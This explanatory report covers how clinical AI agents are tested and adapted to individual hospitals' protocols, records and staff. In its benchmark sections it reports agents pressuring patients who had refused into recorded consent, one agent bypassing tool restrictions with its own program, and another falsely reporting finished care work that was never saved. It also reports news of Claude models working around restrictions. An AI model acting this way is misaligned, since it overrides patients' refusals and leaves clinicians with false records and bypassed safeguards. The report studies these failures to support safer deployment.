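Agents had the handbook, but on average they opened only 29.3% of the documents that the correct solution relied on. This figure may be too low for approval requests, because those solutions refer to rules by internal codes that agents rarely mentioned. Combinations that read more of the relevant documents generally completed more tasks, although this may be because more capable models do both.

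In failures where the agent misread a criterion, it had opened an average of 18.5% of the relevant documents, compared with 44.0% where it made a poor medical or procedural judgement. More reading might have prevented many of the misread criteria, but avoiding the poor judgements would also require better reasoning about medicine and procedure.

### Patients who said no

In 15 of the 25 care management tasks, the patient, played by a language model, refuses at first. The handbook lets the caller clear up a few facts. After that, a clear refusal is final, and the caller should record it and explain how to join later.

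In one case, an agent using GPT-5.4 phoned a patient with diabetes and kidney failure about joining a programme. The patient was managing well and said that every programme added paperwork. The agent kept asking questions and offering different versions until the patient gave in, then recorded that it had consent. Pressured consent of this kind accounted for 337 failures, or 5.7% of the total.

Another call was counted as a success. A patient with heart failure had refused to join because she valued her independence and was tired of such calls. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, said it would not contact her daughter and could not guarantee any benefits. She then agreed to join, and revealed that she was taking her blood thinner only every other day because of the cost.

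Her agreement could have prevented a stroke if she had been a real patient. But both agents carried on after a refusal, and the difference between persuading and pressuring is partly a matter of judgement.

The care management scores understate how well agents follow the rules. When a patient refuses at first, the agent passes only if the patient ends up clearly agreeing to join, so an agent that accepted a firm refusal and closed the case, as the handbook requires, would fail. The tasks also asked for a finished care plan, which gave the agents a reason to keep trying despite the handbook's rule. A hospital that judged its agents or human staff by the number of patients enrolled would create the same conflict.

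### Finding the rule and applying it

An agent can fail because it never finds the right rule or because it applies the rule badly. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on both. It tested 16 AI systems on auditing 750 past cases from the Boston records in MIMIC. One question was whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system could answer yes or no, or say that data were missing or that the case was medically ambiguous. It also had to work out which policies in a library applied.

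Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. Three AI models produced the reference answers, and clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed with 64 of 70.

The systems cited mostly relevant policies but missed many others that applied. Depending on the system, 76% to 90% of the policies it cited governed the case, but it cited only 41% to 70% of all the policies that governed the case. When handling a potassium order, such an agent might find the replacement protocol but miss a separate policy for patients with kidney disease.

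Removing the library, however, made no reliable difference. Among five systems tested on 148 cases with and without it, the changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 2.7, and all could have been due to chance. The apparent contrast with the Australian result may come from the kind of rules tested. Many of the policies were well-known guidelines, such as the international criteria for kidney injury, which models have probably seen many times in training, and some of the questions spelled out part of the rule. Australian billing rules are much more obscure and change often. A hospital's own protocol is closer to the Australian rules in this respect, because it may never have been in the training data.

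Systems sometimes reached correct answers without following proper procedure. Clinicians had listed prohibited shortcuts for each question, such as treating the time of an order as the time the procedure took place. Counting correct answers that used a shortcut as wrong lowered accuracy by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell the most, from 72.7% to 57.9%, so about one in five of its correct answers used a shortcut.

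*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 models follow clinical guidelines when they don't have to search for them. Each model received the relevant guideline and a description of a patient, and had to work through the steps to a decision. The test used 7,458 artificial cases based on 440 English and Chinese guidelines. The most accurate model reached the right decision in about 76% of cases. When the models had to ask for the patient's details one question at a time, the best score was 45%.

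The researchers also measured how closely each model followed the guideline's steps. A language model scored how well each of the model's steps matched each step in the guideline, from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match). A program then lined up the two sequences in order, allowing one step to pair with several, and averaged the mismatch over the pairs:

cost = average of (1 − match score)

Suppose a guideline calls for checking the kidneys, then the potassium level, then whether the patient can swallow, and a model skips the kidney check. If the other two steps match fully and the skipped step has a similarity of 0.2 to the closest step the model took, the penalty is (0.8 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 27%. A model that followed every step in order would have a penalty of zero.

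GPT-5.4 had the lowest cost, 28%, but reached the right decision in only 63% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a slightly higher cost, 32%, and was right in 75%. Models could also reach the right decision after skipping steps, adding unnecessary ones or taking them in the wrong order. For example, skipping the kidney check doesn't change the dose for a patient with normal kidneys, so a test that checked only the dose would miss the mistake.

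These scores are much lower than in AusClinBench, where every model answered at least 90% of the paired questions correctly when it had the clause. Part of the gap is probably because AusClinBench included newer models. But a clause usually settles one point, while a guideline has many branches and the model has to choose the right one at each step. The finding that 86% of failures were recall failures therefore applies to short rules. With longer procedures, we should expect a larger share of failures to remain even when the model has the text.

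Potassium protocols vary in how hard they are for an agent to follow. The MedAgentBench dosing rule requires only arithmetic. Houston Methodist's ICU protocol adds several steps, from checking for kidney failure to scheduling the next test, and an agent could miss any of them even when it has the protocol's text.

### What agents do when a rule is missing

Suppose a hospital forgot to fill in the threshold that MedAgentBench's potassium template leaves blank. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes several responses to missing information. The agent could ask for the threshold and wait, ask but proceed without waiting, proceed and state its assumption, or proceed and treat its assumption as fact.

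*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when not to act. It does not count an agent as abstaining if the agent silently chooses a default, or acts first and adds a warning afterwards. This is a sensible standard for potassium dosing, because a note saying "assumed a threshold of 3.5" could reach the nurse after the dose had started.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an agent that fills a gap with a default is making a decision for the user, and should instead ask for the specific item it lacks. The paper counts information as missing when, for example, a tool's required field is empty. That check would stop an agent from sending an order without a dose, but it might not reveal a missing local rule. An order form has a field for the dose but usually none for the protocol behind it, so an agent could complete the form using another hospital's numbers.

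Agents often guess when they should defer. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, the 16 systems answered yes or no 21% to 55% of the time when the right response was to defer. They made the opposite mistake, deferring when the record did settle the question, in 7% to 17% of cases.

One case involved a patient with liver disease and fluid in the abdomen. Such fluid can become infected, but staff had not sampled it, so nobody could tell whether it was infected. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway, and seven of them answered that there was no infection. GPT-5.6 Sol identified that staff had never done the test but still answered that there was no infection.

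Asking a system the same question again often would not reveal that its answer was a guess. When the researchers ran five systems three times on each of 148 cases, each system gave the same wrong answer all three times in 14% to 21% of cases.

Agents also stop before finishing a task, though not always out of caution. In *χ-Bench*, 15.6% of failures involved an agent that stopped or got stuck, but nearly half of those had reached the 30-minute time limit. The others included agents that went round in circles, closed a case too early, or refused to act. A refusal is safe for the patient only if someone finds out about it in time. If an agent refused to act on a potassium result of 2.9 at 3 a.m. and alerted nobody, the patient would be worse off than if the nurse had never relied on the agent.

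### What agents do when something blocks them

An agent that is blocked may look for a workaround. In one *χ-Bench* task, an agent using Kimi K2.6 called a tool by the wrong name. The error message listed the correct names, but the agent ignored them and wrote its own program to connect to the system directly. It ran out of time before doing any of the work.

In another task, the system kept rejecting the dates that an agent using Grok 4.3 entered. The agent stopped trying to save its work and reported that it had completed the patient's assessment and care plan, though none of this was in the record. This would be the more dangerous failure in a hospital, because staff would have no reason to do the work themselves.

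These failures happened in a simulation, but similar behaviour has affected real systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside websites and servers during tests, sometimes by working around restrictions.

A hospital can't solve this by forbidding agents to try a second method, because the second method is sometimes the official one. At HealthONE, registered nurses can't pause an order, so the correct procedure is to discontinue it and enter a new one. At another hospital, a pharmacist might have deliberately blocked changes to a potassium order, and entering a new order would bypass the block. The agent could get the same error message at both hospitals, and would need to know the local rule to decide whether to enter a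 new order or call the pharmacist.

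## How can an agent be fitted to a particular hospital?

A hospital can put its rules in documents the agent searches, in instructions the agent reads, or in the software that accepts the agent's orders. It can also store local cases for the agent to consult, or train the model on them. These methods address different kinds of local variation, so a hospital will usually need more than one.

### Searching the hospital's own documents

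Retrieval suits rules that exist in writing but are too numerous for the agent to read every time, such as dosing protocols and antibiotic guides. Staff split the documents into passages and index them. When a question comes in, a program picks the passages that best match it and gives them to the model along with the question. The model stays the same. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025), which describes a system for searching the UK's national guidelines, says a hospital could easily swap in its own documents.

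*Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model* (Morales, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around the antibiotic guide of Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in São Paulo. The researchers divided the guide into 249 passages and labelled each with the name of its protocol. In a small test on simulated cases, the system found the right protocol 83% of the time. GPT-4, since superseded, then had to pick the right treatment from that protocol. Eyre, Corrigan and colleagues tested a similar system, restricted to the guidelines of Oxford University Hospitals, in *An antibiotic chatbot*. Its performance depended partly on finding and applying the right section, and the researchers wanted to refine it before clinical use, according to EMJ's *AI Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Clinical Promise*.

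Retrieval usually helps, but not always. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies, of which 17 used retrieval, 7 used further training and 11 combined methods. In one study, access to a cardiology guideline raised ChatGPT-4o's accuracy from 71.1% to 92.1%, though the percentages are consistent with a test of only 38 questions. In another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better without retrieval on 2,000 cases from MIMIC. Retrieval also made a small model worse at answering questions about sleep medicine, until the researchers split the documents by heading and improved the search.

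The review also found that models with strong reasoning gained little from retrieval. That probably doesn't apply to local rules, because a model may be able to work out what a published guideline recommends, but it can't deduce a dose that one hospital's committee chose. In the Australian test, supplying the clause that applied corrected most of the wrong answers.

The main maintenance task is removing old documents. When the London intensive care unit lowered its potassium threshold from 4.5 to 3.6, staff would have had to add the new guideline to an agent's documents and remove the old one. The two versions were presumably worded much alike, so a search for similar text could return either. At Houston Methodist, a search for "potassium replacement" could return the ward, intensive care and outpatient protocols, which give three different doses for a level of 3.3. Labelling documents by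 date and ward would let the search exclude the wrong ones, as long as someone kept the labels correct.

A search can also return only part of a rule. Enda and colleagues examined this at Hokkaido with questions that required filtering or counting. When a single search found only some of the passages needed, all 21 answers were wrong. In a potassium protocol, the missing passage might be the one that excludes patients with kidney failure. The Hokkaido platform therefore lets the agent keep searching and read whole sections.

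Converting documents into a searchable form can also introduce errors. Enda and colleagues later found one such error in both their collection and their answer key, so an agent that repeated it would have passed the test.

### Instructions and skill files

Some local knowledge, such as which blood test a clinic cannot do or whom to call at night, isn't in any protocol. Staff can write it as instructions that the agent reads at the start of every task. If there are too many instructions, staff can put them in skill files, which the agent opens as needed. The Hokkaido agent always has a one-line description of each of its 21 skills and loads the rest of a skill on demand. Developers write the skills, but users can also save a successful procedure as a "recipe" and share it with their group.

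A hospital needs to put someone in charge of an agent's instructions and retest the agent after each edit. Patel and colleagues found that small changes in wording or format routinely shifted accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points. Instructions can also contradict each other. The São Paulo chatbot is instructed to consult papers and websites when the protocols have no answer, but also not to recommend drugs that the protocols don't cover. If a doctor asked about an infection missing from the protocols, the chatbot's answer would depend on which instruction it followed.

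An agent can also write its own skills by practising. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills*, tested this with three models small enough for a hospital to run itself. The method works as follows:

1. The agent attempts practice tasks in a simulated record system, usually three times each.
2. A larger model, DeepSeek V3.2, judges every step and writes a short rule explaining why it was right or how to correct it. The rule may not contain patient identifiers, system addresses or numbers specific to the case.
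3. During a new task, a program finds the five most similar practice tasks, then the moment within them that most resembles the agent's current situation.
4. The agent receives the rule from that moment before it chooses its next step.

These rules raised the average success rate on MedAgentBench's 300 tasks from 41.2% to 60.9%. Another method, A-Mem, stored the raw record of past attempts and did worse than using no memory.

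| Model | No memory | Raw past attempts (A-Mem) | Written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.7% | 47.7% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.3% | 24.0% | 60.3% |
| GLM4-32B | 23.7% | 19.7% | 51.0% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that raw records mislead the agent because cases that share words can need different actions. Without the step of first finding the right task, the best model's score fell from 71.3% to 56.7%.

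With skills, that model finished every task, but 28.7% of its answers were still wrong. Without skills, 36.3% of its tasks ended in a wrong answer, and skills lowered this share for the other two models as well. The paper treats a wrong answer as a milder failure than a crash, but in a hospital it would often be worse, because staff notice a crash and may miss a wrong answer.

Skills of this kind contain methods rather than local numbers, which in principle makes them easier to move between hospitals. For example, a skill might include a step for comparing the latest potassium result with the protocol's threshold, but the agent would still need the hospital's protocol. Yang and colleagues used only one simulated environment, and they expect each new hospital to need its own simulator and clinicians to write realistic practice tasks.

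### Limits in the ordering software

A hospital can also program its ordering software to reject certain orders, whoever places them. For potassium, it might set a maximum single dose or block orders to give a concentrated solution through an arm drip. The software applies these limits even when the agent has misread the protocol. They are a good way to handle differences between hospitals in equipment, drug stock and authority when one wrong order could do serious harm.

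Checks in the ordering software can also catch errors in the protocol itself. The São Paulo guide, as Morales and colleagues print it, lists 12 mg of daptomycin once a day as one treatment for meningitis. Doctors dose this antibiotic by body weight, so the entry almost certainly should be 12 mg per kilogram, or 840 mg for someone who weighs 70 kg. An agent that retrieved the entry correctly would still order one seventieth of that dose. A minimum dose set in the ordering software would block the order.

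Fixed rules can change practice a great deal. In 2019 and 2020, Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, built decision trees for some common conditions into its record software. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose within a year from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. Other efforts to improve care ran at the same time, so the rise wasn't due to the software alone. The rules covered only a small part of what the clinics treated, which is one reason Penda later added a language model.

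The upkeep is easy to forget because the same rule now exists in both the protocol and the software. If a hospital raised a dose only in the protocol, the software would block correct orders, and an agent might look for a way round the block. A limit can also be wrong from the start. For example, HealthONE's notice about cancelling potassium orders, taken literally, would cancel them for the patients who qualify.

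### A memory of local cases

Past cases can reveal unwritten habits, such as which of two similar drugs a unit prefers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HEM-Med*, tried to separate such habits from practice that hospitals share. They used 90,545 records from 149 hospitals in eICU, an American intensive care database.

For each drug a patient received, a language model picks the diagnosis, procedure or abnormal test that best explains it, or none. The system then counts how often doctors give the drug to patients with that sign, at all hospitals and at each one. Suppose 60% of patients with low potassium receive potassium chloride overall, and 80% do at one hospital:

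local deviation = 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20

The system stores links in a shared memory if they are common enough across at least four hospitals. It stores a deviation of at least 0.12 in the hospital's own memory if enough cases support it. For a new patient, the system combines both memories to score possible drugs, then chooses a set, penalizing drugs that may interact harmfully.

Xiao and colleagues compared HEM-Med's drug lists with what doctors had prescribed. The F1 score, which here measures the overlap between the two lists, was 0.453, against 0.408 for SafeDrug, the best of the eight other methods. Without the separation into shared and local memory, the score fell to 0.422. The separation helped, though an agent whose lists overlap so little with doctors' is far from ready to write orders. The paper also describes two patients at different hospitals for whom HEM-Med matched all five drugs,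 including potassium chloride, but these cases can't be typical when the average is 0.453.

HEM-Med's general and local "knowledge" consists of prescribing patterns and includes no written protocols, which causes a problem with local drug lists. A drug enters a hospital's memory only if it appears in at least four matching cases at that hospital, so the memory can't record that the hospital never uses a drug. The system partly compensates by favouring drugs the hospital uses often, but it has no firm rule against ordering one the pharmacy doesn't stock.

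A small hospital also has few past cases for the memory to store. The average hospital in the data had 608 records and the smallest had one. Xiao and colleagues divided the data by record and do not describe a test on a hospital left out of training, so the gains apply to hospitals already represented in the training data. When any hospital changes a protocol, someone would have to remove the old cases from the memory, or the system would keep recommending the previous practice.

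### Training on local data

Further training, or fine-tuning, adjusts the model's internal numbers using local examples. It suits differences that are hard to put into words, such as a hospital's abbreviations or the way its doctors organise notes. Patel and colleagues found it most effective for narrow tasks with clear answers. In one study, after training on just 350 visits to rural clinics, GPT-3 diagnosed children correctly 87.3% of the time, compared with 91.3% for paediatricians.

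Training is a poor way to store a rule that may change. A model trained on the London unit's earlier orders would have learned the old potassium threshold. To change it, the hospital would need new examples, more training and another round of tests, and nobody could inspect the model directly to check that the old threshold was gone. If the model used retrieval to look up the threshold instead, staff would only need to replace one document.

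Training can also make a model fit one hospital too closely. A system for recognising strokes, which combined training with other methods, was right in 99.0% of cases at the hospital that built it, but in 95.5% and 79.1% of cases in two outside groups of patients. The review's abstract reports that combined systems for stroke triage had accuracy above 90% in outside groups, but this system exceeded 90% in only one of the two.

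Patel and colleagues recommend training for narrow classification, retrieval for questions that a guideline answers, and both for complex work. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. They judged 25 of the 35 studies they reviewed to be at high risk of bias and only one at low risk. The studies also used different tasks and measures, so a higher score for combined systems doesn't prove that combining the methods helped.

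### Penda Health: fitting the tool and coaching the staff

Much of the fitting can be done without changing the model. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, without any extra training. Penda wrote instructions that described its clinics, summarised the relevant guidelines and gave examples of good and bad care. The assistant reads the notes of clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and provide most primary care in Kenya. It displays green for no concern, yellow for advice, and red for a serious problem that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

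An earlier version of the assistant ran only when someone clicked a button, and staff used it in about 60% of visits. Penda made the new version run automatically whenever an officer finished a section of the record. Waiting until the patient left for the pharmacy was too late, because the officer had often already explained the treatment. Penda also stopped the assistant from asking for tests its clinics didn't have, and relaxed the alerts about incomplete patient histories because, though reasonable, they were too frequent for staff to act on.

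Korom and colleagues randomly assigned about half of the officers at 15 clinics to have the assistant, then compared 39,849 visits. Physicians looked for errors in a sample of the notes without knowing in which visits officers had used it. In the first month, officers had training but no continuing encouragement. Then Penda introduced coaching from colleagues, told officers how often they left red alerts unresolved, and praised those who used the assistant well.

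| Kind of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the officer could see the alerts. The share later fell to 20% among officers with the assistant but stayed at 40% among the others. Coaching probably contributed, but Penda also improved the instructions and made the assistant much faster during the first month. The study can't separate these effects. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

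Better notes did not clearly lead to better health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later randomised trial of 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Experts rated treatment plans as better when officers had the assistant. However, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the assistant, but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so there may have been a modest benefit or none.

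The trial added no incentives to use the assistant. Experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. It is unclear whether coaching would have produced a clear benefit, because neither study compared coached and uncoached officers using the same version. The trial also began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in its comparison group had probably used the assistant before and learned from it, which would make the difference between the groups smaller.

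### Moving the potassium agent

To move a potassium agent from Houston Methodist's intensive care unit to the units in Groningen, with the procedures described earlier, staff would have to change something in every part of the task.

| Part of the task | Houston Methodist | Groningen | What staff replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to test again | 2 or 8 hours after a dose | About six times a day | Schedule |
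| Information needed | Includes kidney failure and chronic heart failure | Creatinine, six-hour urine output, use of a kidney machine | Search tools |
| Rule at 3.3 mmol/L | 60 mmol | Pump rate, aiming for 3.8 to 4.5 | Protocol |
| Permitted action | Order a dose | Recommend a pump rate and the time of the next test | Ordering tools and limits |
| Result of 2.9 | Notify physician | No call unless below 2.8 | Contact rule |
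| Failing kidneys | Exclude unless prescriber says otherwise | Include, with a lower target | Protocol and eligibility check |

The search tools would also need Groningen's codes for each test, and staff would have to delete any Houston cases from the agent's memory. If the developers had trained the model on Houston's orders, it would be safest to return to the version from before that training. Otherwise the model might use a Houston dose whenever the new protocol was unclear.

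The general model could stay, and so could skills such as ignoring withdrawn results, checking for a dose already on order, and confirming afterwards that the potassium rose. These skills are useful at both hospitals because they don't depend on a particular threshold, but they rely on tools that work differently in each record system.

There is also a good case for leaving the dose calculation to existing software, since Groningen already had a program that did it reliably. An agent could gather the missing information, pass it to that program and report the result. The hospital would then have only one copy of the dosing rule to maintain, and the agent would have fewer chances to make a mistake.

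### When local practice is poor

An agent that learns from a hospital's records will also learn the hospital's bad habits. In the Penda trial's antibiotic review, 79% of feverish patients in the comparison group received antibiotics. Experts judged the treatment decision, including any decision to withhold antibiotics, right in only 46% of cases. An agent trained to match those prescriptions would score well by repeating the mistakes. Training on potassium orders carries the same risk, because most potassium replacements at the three Pennsylvania hospitals went to patients whose potassium level wasn't low.

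Shared memories can spread a habit further. At Hokkaido, a user can save a recipe after a task goes well, but a task can seem to go well even if the agent skipped a check that would matter for another patient.

One response is to let the agent follow a hospital's own rules and preferences only within general safety limits. The HEM-Med results give this some support. Among the drugs doctors had prescribed, 11.7% of pairs could interact. In HEM-Med's recommendations, the share was 12.5% without the step that penalises interactions and 8.3% with it. Adding the step also brought the recommendations closer to doctors' prescriptions.

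But HEM-Med weakens the penalty for drug pairs that doctors often prescribe together. This can be reasonable, since doctors may combine such drugs deliberately and monitor the patient. However, it also means that the more often doctors prescribe a dangerous pair, the less the system penalizes it. A firm safety limit shouldn't depend on how often staff break it. If some patients need an exception, a named clinician can approve it.

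General limits also have to allow for legitimate local differences. A ban on potassium through an arm drip would suit London's concentrated syringes but block proper treatment at Houston's outpatient clinic. A limit on the concentration and rate for each route would work at both.

Even well-chosen limits would still allow a lot of poor practice. They could stop the MedAgentBench rule from ordering 110 mEq at once, but a small, unnecessary dose for a patient whose potassium is 4.0 would pass every safety check. To keep the agent from learning that habit, a hospital could teach it from the written protocol and use past orders only to find where staff depart from the protocol. Someone would then have to decide which departures were mistakes and which were good judgement. It wasn't possible to tell the two apart in the London audit, and an agent learning from the same records would have no better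 way to do so.

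## What does a test at one hospital show about another?

A hospital considering an agent usually has test results from another hospital. If the two hospitals differ only in their mix of patients, it can use simple arithmetic to estimate the agent's error rate from those results. This estimate can be badly wrong if the hospitals also differ in their rules, records or staff.

### Adjusting for a different mix of patients

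Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers may carry the result of an experiment over to a population in which nobody has done the experiment. In their simplest example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, the answer for New York is the average of the Los Angeles results for each age group, weighted by the share of New Yorkers in that group:

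P*(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | do(a), z) P*(z)

For an AI agent, the symbols could mean the following:

- a is the use of the agent, and "do(a)" means that the hospital introduces it deliberately, as in an experiment.
- y is a serious error.
- z is the kind of case, such as routine or complex.
- P(y | do(a), z) is the error rate for each kind of case at the hospital that ran the test.
- P*(z) is the share of each kind of case at the new hospital. The asterisk always marks the new hospital.
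- Σ_z means adding up the results for all kinds of case.
- P*(y | do(a)) is the error rate to expect at the new hospital.

Suppose the agent makes a serious error in 2% of routine cases and 10% of complex ones. The hospital that tested it has 90% routine cases and 10% complex ones, and the new hospital has 60% and 40%:

Tested hospital: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

New hospital: 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%

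The agent's error rate for each kind of case is the same at both hospitals, but its overall error rate nearly doubles at the new one. The new hospital can predict this increase before installing the agent by counting the complex cases in its own records. The earlier estimate of false sepsis alerts at hospitals with older patients used the same method.

The calculation assumes that the error rate for each kind of case stays the same. If pharmacists at the tested hospital caught half of the agent's errors before they reached a patient, and the new hospital has no pharmacist to check the orders, both error rates would double.

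| | Routine cases | Complex cases | Overall, 90/10 mix | Overall, 60/40 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists catch half of the errors | 2% | 10% | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Nobody checks | 4% | 20% | 5.6% | 10.4% |

The new hospital would expect 5.2% and get 10.4%. A different protocol could have a similar effect. If the new hospital's protocol excludes patients with heart failure and the agent never finds the page that says so, errors would rise among complex cases and stay the same among routine ones. The hospital could not detect either problem by counting patients.

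Pearl and Bareinboim handle such differences by drawing a diagram of what causes what and marking each part that might work differently in the new population. If only the population's age differs, the formula holds. The formula generally fails if a mark points directly at the outcome, and if every part is marked, nothing from the experiment carries over. For an agent that places orders, there are reasons to mark the record codes, the protocol, the staff who check the orders and the equipment.

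How cases are grouped matters too. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers failed to record age and sorted people by language skill instead. A New Yorker might be much older than someone in Los Angeles with the same language skill, and so respond differently to treatment. The label "complex" could have the same problem. If one hospital applies it to anyone taking more than ten drugs and another leaves it to the doctor's judgement, the 10% error rate measured at one may not apply to the other. It would be safer to group cases by whatever makes the agent go wrong, such as kidney failure or a missing test result.

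The mix of cases can also change once a hospital starts using the agent. If doctors keep the difficult patients for themselves, the agent will handle fewer complex cases than expected from last year's records.

### Can anyone certify a model for every hospital?

The usual test of whether a system will work elsewhere is external validation, which means testing it on data from a site that supplied none of its training data. A model that passes is often called "validated". Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue against this use of the word in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, because patients and measurement methods differ between places and change over time.

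One of their examples is a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will die in hospital. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its average AUROC was a respectable 0.77, but a new site could expect a value between 0.63 and 0.87. The model's risk estimates were much less dependable. For every 100 deaths it predicted, a new site could expect between 23 and 189 actual deaths.

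Another model detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. This fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients who were alike in age, weight, pain and similar traits, and to 0.52, hardly better than guessing, when they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the request. The model had apparently learned a good deal about how the hospital took its X-rays, which would help little at a hospital that took them differently.

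In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) object to requiring a model to work everywhere. They imagine a hospital that builds a system to identify patients at risk of a contagious bowel infection. The system works well there but fails at a rural partner hospital, because the first hospital has a programme to control antibiotic use and the second doesn't. They see no reason for the first hospital to stop using it. They warn that insisting on universal rules often produces systems that are mediocre at many sites when they could have been good at one.

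Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly. Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, whether or not the patients in them resemble those a hospital will treat. Testing on an external dataset also can't show what a particular hospital's staff will do with the model's output.

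Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care and one of Youssef's co-authors, has proposed that hospitals share "recipes" for training and testing models, and that each hospital then build or check its own model. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), Shah distinguishes models based purely on biology, which should work for everyone, from models of hospital operations. Shah would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai.

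This distinction is useful but not fully reliable. The hip fracture model depended on the hospital's equipment and routines, even though an X-ray of a bone looks like purely biological data.

An agent doesn't usually need local training, so the most useful method for hospitals to share would be one for testing it. For example, they could share a list of difficult potassium cases, such as a withdrawn result, a dose already on order or a patient whose kidneys are failing, and each hospital could write the correct responses under its own protocol.

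These writers agree that one good result elsewhere isn't enough to validate a model, but they disagree about what should follow from that. Van Calster and colleagues want more external studies at many sites, as well as a local test before use. Futoma and colleagues accept that only data from several hospitals can show whether a model generalises. Youssef and colleagues would replace external validation altogether, which is harder to defend.

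### The case for shared evidence

Testing every model at every hospital takes a lot of work. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that Stanford needed 115 hours over eight to ten months to audit two models. The models identified patients who might benefit from a conversation about the care they would want if they became gravely ill. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes the work, which included calculating how many patients the audit needed, getting clinicians to judge those patients, and comparing their judgements with the models' predictions. A large hospital can spare 115 hours, which is about three weeks of one person's time. The delay may be a bigger problem, because a developer can release a new version of an agent in less than eight months.

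Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, doubted that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in its own clinical care, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Experts* (2025). If he was right, asking every hospital to do so is unrealistic. Validation is hardest for small hospitals. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a review, found that rural projects lacked equipment, specialist staff, money and enough patients.

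A small hospital may have too few patients to validate a model quickly, and more money wouldn't fix that. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients who have the condition. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, the hospital would need to follow 5,000 to 10,000 patients, which could take years. Even among 78 external validation studies published in 2010, 46% had fewer than 100 cases of the outcome, according to *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets*.

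Adapting a model to each site takes even more effort. *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection* describes models that predict infections after surgery. Updating them with local data improved their ranking of patients at two academic hospitals, but each site needed many records and a lot of work to clean them.

Evidence from many sites can also predict how a system will do at a new one. Researchers can check this by building a model on data from all hospitals but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each hospital. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* did this for a model that predicts harm to babies who grow too slowly in the womb. The combined AUROC was 0.82, and the differences between hospitals were no larger than chance would produce, so another hospital of the same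 kind could reasonably expect a similar result. The average predicted risk was less consistent, mainly because of one hospital with few patients.

The same method can also show that a model doesn't transfer well between hospitals. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* covers 328 dialysis patients at four centres, whose records sometimes didn't match the drugs they were taking. The model for identifying these mismatches had an AUROC of 0.72 on the data used to build it. At centres left out of that data, the AUROC ranged from 0.46, which is worse than guessing, to 0.79. Some of this spread is probably chance, because each centre had only 70 to 100 patients, but a manager at a fifth centre still couldn't sensibly rely on the 0.72.

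The spread in a system's performance between sites is therefore more useful to a new hospital than the average. If a system has done about equally well at twenty varied hospitals, a short local check may be enough. If it did well at ten and badly at ten, it needs a thorough check. Language models might narrow the spread for some tasks. In *Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn intensive care measurements into short written summaries and made predictions from those. Across three groups of patients, these predictions had a smaller relative drop in accuracy at a new hospital than predictions made by other methods.

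Evidence from several sites often doesn't exist. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on models that predict lung and breathing problems around surgery. Only nine included a test at a truly separate institution.

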